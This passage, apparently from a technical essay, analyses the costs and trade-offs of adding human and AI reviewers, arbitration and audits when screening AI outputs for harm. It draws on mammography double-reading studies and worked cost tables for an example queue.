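The auditor must be able to recognise harmful outputs that the reviewers miss. An auditor who recognises only half of the harmful outputs in the sample will produce an estimate half as large as it should be. Auditors therefore need more time and better evidence than the reviewers had, such as access to the sources an answer cites.

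Outputs that both reviewers flag need auditing too, but a small sample is enough. The same queue has about 283 of these, 213 of which are harmless, so auditing 50 of them would reveal about 38 false flags.

A team that escalates by confidence already has part of an audit, because people label the calibration sample regardless of how confident the judge is. If the team adds some randomly chosen outputs every week, including ones the judge was sure about, it can use the same labels to keep the threshold up to date and find the judge's confident mistakes.

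## What each extra reviewer costs and when to stop adding them

Second reviews, arbitration and audits compete for the same budget, so a team has to compare them in money. The expected cost of checking one output has four parts:

cost per output = n·c + a·A + f·F + m·M.

- *n* is the average number of reviews per output, and *c* is the price of a review.
- *a* is the share of outputs that go to arbitration, and *A* is the price of an arbitration.
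- *f* is the share of outputs that get a false flag, and *F* is what a false flag costs.
- *m* is the share of outputs that are harmful and get through, and *M* is what such a miss costs.

Adding a reviewer makes sense only if

misses prevented × M > added reading cost + added arbitration cost + added false-flag cost.

The terms on the right can be negative, for example when arbitration removes false flags. The cost of a miss is usually the hardest figure to estimate, but a team only has to decide whether it exceeds the break-even cost, which is the right-hand side divided by the number of misses prevented. The rule uses averages, so a team that fears a rare catastrophe may reasonably pay more than the rule would justify.

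### Two economic studies of breast screening

In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016) costed 28,636 digital mammograms from a programme in Barcelona. Two radiologists had read each mammogram separately and settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration. The researchers used the first radiologist's decisions to represent single reading. They also costed a mixed strategy, with two readers for a woman's first screen and one for later screens.

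| | Total cost | Cancers found | Cost of each extra cancer, compared with single reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | €1,135,445 | 137 | |
| Mixed strategy | €1,188,756 | 138 | about €53,300 |
| Double reading | €1,318,968 | 148 | €16,684 |

Double reading cost €183,523 more and found 11 more cancers. About 72% of the extra money paid for staff, mainly to read and settle disagreements, and nearly all the rest paid for additional tests.

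The mixed strategy did badly because ten of the 11 extra cancers were in women who had been screened before. Posso and colleagues ruled it out because a programme willing to pay €53,300 to detect one more cancer could detect ten more for about €13,000 each by giving everyone two readers. But there was only one extra cancer among the first-time women, so the result could easily be different in another programme.

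Posso and colleagues conclude that double reading appears not to be cost-effective with digital mammograms, though they call their results inconclusive. They argue partly from the cost of each extra cancer detected, €16,684, which is about twice the average cost per cancer under single reading (€8,287). But an extra cancer will nearly always cost more than the average, because the first reader has already found the easier ones. Double reading's value depends on whether finding another cancer early is worth €16,684, which they couldn't judge because they didn't measure the effect on women's health. They also found no significant difference in detection rates, but their test treated the two strategies as if they involved different women, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

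The second study is about replacing a reader. In the British CADET II trial, one reader used computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. This found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers without the software found 7.06. But the reader with software recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for the two readers. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, worked out what this meant for large screening units, per 1,000 women:

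| | Change in cost with one reader and software |
|---|---|
| Reading | −£1,176 |
| Extra recalls | +£764 |
| Equipment, upgrades and maintenance | +£619 |
| Training | +£20 |
| Total | +£227 |

Five extra recalls per 1,000 women used up 65% of the saving on reading. A reading cost £1.17, while the tests after a recall cost £153 on average, so one extra recall cancelled the saving from about 130 readings. The software would have broken even at about 3.5 extra recalls per 1,000 women.

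The result also depended on whose time the software saved. If all the readers had been radiologists, the software would have saved £320 per 1,000 women, but with only lower-paid readers it would have increased costs by £849. The model did not include arbitration between the reader and the software. Guerriero and colleagues warn that arbitrating every disagreement would not be cost-effective, because the software made so many false marks.

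### The queue of 10,000 outputs with prices

The same calculation works for the example queue, in which 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and each reviewer has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The prices below are illustrative:

- A human review costs $5, the figure that Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, use as an example. That would pay for three minutes at $100 an hour.
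- An AI review costs $0.01, the upper figure in the same example.
- An arbitration by a person costs $25. The ratio of five to one comes from breast screening, where *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* cites averages of 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for a single reading.
- A false flag costs $50, for example in rewriting a sound answer and dealing with a customer who had to wait.
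- A miss costs $500.

As before, the second reviewer under either-flags or both-must-flag reads only the outputs on which a second verdict could change the result. With independent human reviewers, the costs to the nearest $100 are:

| Rule | Reading | Arbitration | False flags | Misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | $50,000 | $0 | $24,800 | $10,000 | $84,800 |
| Either-flags | $97,100 | $0 | $48,300 | $2,000 | $147,400 |
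| Both-must-flag | $52,900 | $0 | $1,200 | $18,000 | $72,100 |
| Arbitration of disagreements | $100,000 | $24,300 | $3,600 | $5,200 | $133,100 |

Both-must-flag is the cheapest option, although it misses more harmful outputs than any other. This assumes that the second reviewer isn't swayed by knowing that every output they see has already been flagged. If both reviewers must read everything to keep the second one blinded, the cost rises to about $119,200 and using one reviewer becomes cheapest.

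The next table repeats the calculation with an error correlation of 0.4, with misses that cost ten times as much, and with AI reviewers of the same accuracy. It assumes that the arbitrator is as accurate on disputed outputs as on others, which is optimistic. Totals are in thousands of dollars.

| Reviewers | Cost of a miss | Error correlation | One | Either-flags | Both-must-flag | Arbitration | Cheapest |
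|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $500 | 0 | 84.8 | 147.4 | 72.1 | 133.1 | Both-must-flag |
| Human | $500 | 0.4 | 84.8 | 141.2 | 78.3 | 133.8 | Both-must-flag |
| Human | $5,000 | 0 | 174.8 | 165.4 | 234.1 | 179.9 | Either-flags |
| Human | $5,000 | 0.4 | 174.8 | 188.0 | 211.5 | 197.8 | One |
| AI | $500 | 0 | 34.9 | 50.5 | 19.3 | 33.3 | Both-must-flag |
| AI | $500 | 0.4 | 34.9 | 44.3 | 25.5 | 34.0 | Both-must-flag |
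| AI | $5,000 | 0 | 124.9 | 68.5 | 181.3 | 80.1 | Either-flags |
| AI | $5,000 | 0.4 | 124.9 | 91.1 | 158.7 | 98.0 | Either-flags |

When misses are expensive, the cheapest rule changes from both-must-flag to either-flags, except with human reviewers whose errors are correlated. An independent second person prevents 16 misses and adds $70,600 in reading and false-flag costs, so adding them saves money if each miss costs more than about $4,400. At a correlation of 0.4, the second person prevents only 9.6 misses, and that threshold rises to about $6,400. If each miss costs $5,000, a team that wrongly assumed independence would hire a second reviewer and lose money.

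Arbitration is never the cheapest choice in this table, but with AI reviewers it would be if a miss cost between about $1,050 and $3,200. That range is the same at both correlations because the three two-reviewer rules differ mainly in how they handle disagreements, and in this example correlation makes disagreements rarer without changing the share of them that are harmful. Arbitration can be cheaper than either-flags only if a false flag costs more than an arbitration.

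### The third and fourth reviewers

Under either-flags, each additional independent reviewer catches 80% of the remaining harmful outputs. Each therefore catches fewer than the one before, but adds almost as many new false flags.

| Reviewer added | Extra harmful outputs caught | Extra false flags | Break-even cost of a miss, human | Break-even cost of a miss, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 16 | 470 | $4,400 | $1,500 |
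| Third | 3.2 | 447 | $20,900 | $7,000 |
| Fourth | 0.64 | 424 | $99,500 | $33,300 |

A team with human reviewers should therefore stop at two unless a miss costs more than about $20,900. Making reviews 500 times cheaper only cuts each break-even price to a third, because a false flag costs the same whoever raises it.

A team that labels data by majority vote can set a target error rate and use the smallest odd number of labels that meets it. If each label is wrong 20% of the time and errors are independent, a 5% target needs seven labels, which give a wrong majority 3.3% of the time. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from this rule and tests cancelling labels that are likely to end up in the minority, predicted from how ambiguous the image is, who the labeller is and how long that person has been working. In simulations on two sets of driving images, cancelling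 over 35% of the repeated labels left more than 99.9% of the majority verdicts unchanged. But an unchanged verdict can still be wrong, and the cancelled labels may include minority opinions worth keeping.

### What an AI review costs now

Developers pay for language models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, lists prices for November 2026. The cheapest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Their most expensive listed models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, cost $8 per million read and $40 per million written.

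A judge that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 would therefore cost about $0.0005 per review with a cheap model and $0.036 with an expensive one. For 10,000 outputs, that is about $4.50 or $360. Willison points out that prices per token can mislead because some models write far more than others to solve the same problem. If the expensive judge wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning per output, each review would cost about $0.42.

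OpenAI's price list includes half-price batch processing for work that can wait. Web searches cost $10 per 1,000, plus tokens, so making one search per output adds at least 1 cent, about 20 times the cost of a cheap model's review. The total is still tiny compared with the cost of human labour. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for labelling by expert oncologists, or up to $25 for three minutes.

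When reviews are cheap, most of the cost comes after a flag is raised. In the example with independent AI reviewers and $500 misses, reading the whole queue twice costs $200, while human arbitration of the 973 disagreements costs $24,300. Without arbitration, false flags cost $48,300 under the either-flags rule. Making the AI reviews free would barely change either total. A more expensive judge that raised fewer false flags could easily save money, since halving one reviewer's 495 false flags would be worth more than $12,000.

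*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives a test for whether to put a cheap screen in front of a costlier review. The screen saves money if it costs less than (1 − the share of items it sends on) times the price of the costlier review. An AI reviewer that costs $0.01 per output and flags 5.75% of the example queue for human review easily passes this test, lowering the review cost from $5 to about $0.30 per output. But the human reviewer never sees the 20 harmful outputs that the AI doesn't flag. The paper therefore advises checking error rates and the quality of the final work as well as the savings.

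### Delay and the arbitrator's hours

The $25 price applies only if a team can buy as much arbitration as it needs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need a proper review, L is the time each one takes and C is the reviewers' available time. At 15 minutes each, the 973 disagreements need about 243 hours. If the arbitrators have only 60 hours, they can examine about a quarter of the cases properly or give each one less than four minutes. Either way, they will probably catch fewer errors than calculated.

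Arbitrators can also become a bottleneck before their hours run out. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) adds a waiting cost to the fee for each escalated item, and allows this cost to rise faster as the queue gets longer. In the simplest standard queueing model, with one arbitrator, random arrivals and variable case lengths, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (cases the arbitrator can decide per hour − cases arriving per hour).

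If an arbitrator can decide four disagreements an hour, each one takes an average of 30 minutes from arrival to decision when two arrive per hour, two and a half hours when 3.6 arrive, and five hours when 3.8 arrive. A new reviewer who adds only 0.2 disagreements per hour can double the delay. The team should add the cost of that delay to the price of the new reviewer.

Reviewers may check less when the queue is long. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), they need a stronger warning sign before checking an AI output when the queue is congested, because every minute of checking delays the tasks behind it. They check more when a missed error would do more harm or when checking is more effective. Arbitration can add to the queue. In the AI screening trials, the two London centres had 53% more arbitrations when AI replaced the second reader.

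### Other ways to spend the money

The next table starts with one human reviewer and assumes each miss costs $5,000, so an option is worthwhile if it costs less than $5,000 per miss prevented. The added cost includes the cost of false flags.

| What the team adds | Added cost | Misses prevented | Cost per miss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar second person, error correlation 0.4 | $61,200 | 9.6 | $6,400 |
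| A better single reviewer instead, at $10 per review | $40,100 | 10 | $4,000 |
| A different second person, error correlation 0.1 | $68,300 | 14.4 | $4,700 |
| An equally accurate AI reviewer, error correlation 0.4 | $14,200 | 9.6 | $1,500 |
| A similar second person for risky outputs only | $12,100 | 6.7 | $1,800 |
| A thorough audit of 1,885 passed outputs | $47,100 | 4 | $11,800 |

The better reviewer in the second row has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. This reviewer costs twice as much per review, but raising 198 fewer false flags offsets some of the extra cost. A gap this large is plausible, since the radiologists in the Dutch series by Duijm and colleagues differed even more in sensitivity.

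*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) examined a related choice, whether to train language models on good labels at $1 each, weak ones at $0.10 each, or a mixture. Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, and buying only good ones worked best above $1,024. In part of the range between, a mixture worked best. These thresholds apply to the models and tasks in that study, but they suggest that large numbers of cheap labels are most useful when a team can't afford enough good ones.

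Adding a different kind of reviewer helps only if its errors differ from those of the other reviewers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges had an average error correlation of about 0.21 on one benchmark and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11. The AI row in the table also holds only if the AI is as accurate as the person. If the AI flagged twice as many sound outputs as the person, most of its price advantage could disappear.

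In the row on risky outputs, an AI score selects 2,000 outputs that contain 70 of the 100 harmful ones. The second person reads only the selected outputs that the first person passed. This costs less than a third as much per miss prevented as having the second person read the whole queue, but the other 30 harmful outputs get no second reading.

Several studies support giving some answers more reviews than others. Saha and colleagues have an AI judge score answers repeatedly, with most of the repeats going to the answers whose scores vary most. Suppose there are 100 scores to divide between two answers, and the scores have a variance of 1 for the first answer and 9 for the second. Giving the first answer 10 scores and the second 90 makes both averages equally precise, while an even split would leave the second average with almost twice the variance. On real data, their method needed about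 half as many scores as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error. It doesn't correct a judge's consistent bias.

*ACT as Human* (2025) had an AI critic choose which AI labels people should check. Checking as many labels as the AI had got wrong was not quite enough, because the critic missed some errors. Checking 10% more labels nearly closed the resulting gap in model performance on four of six datasets. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead sends a cheap judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger AI judge. But on prose without a reference answer, every judge it tested was close to chance and still confident, so confidence scores would not identify which of those outputs to escalate.

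The audit looks poor in the table because it mainly measures errors. Even a perfect auditor, at $25 per output, would find only about 4 of the 20 misses by checking 20% of the passed outputs. Cheap AI labels can make an audit budget go further. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) combines a cheap rating of every item with expensive ratings of a sample, and works out how large the sample should be. If the cheap rater's errors are too large compared with the natural variation in the expensive ratings, it is best to drop the cheap rater. *The RAT* (2026) reports such a case, in which many verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, an older model with a high false-positive rate, could not replace a modest number of human labels.

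Planting known harmful outputs is a cheaper way to measure what a second reviewer would add. Having two people review 200 of them costs $2,000. Both reviewers would miss about eight of the same outputs if their errors were independent and about 21 if their errors had a correlation of 0.4. The number they both miss would therefore give the team a good idea of whether its break-even price is closer to $4,400 or $6,400.
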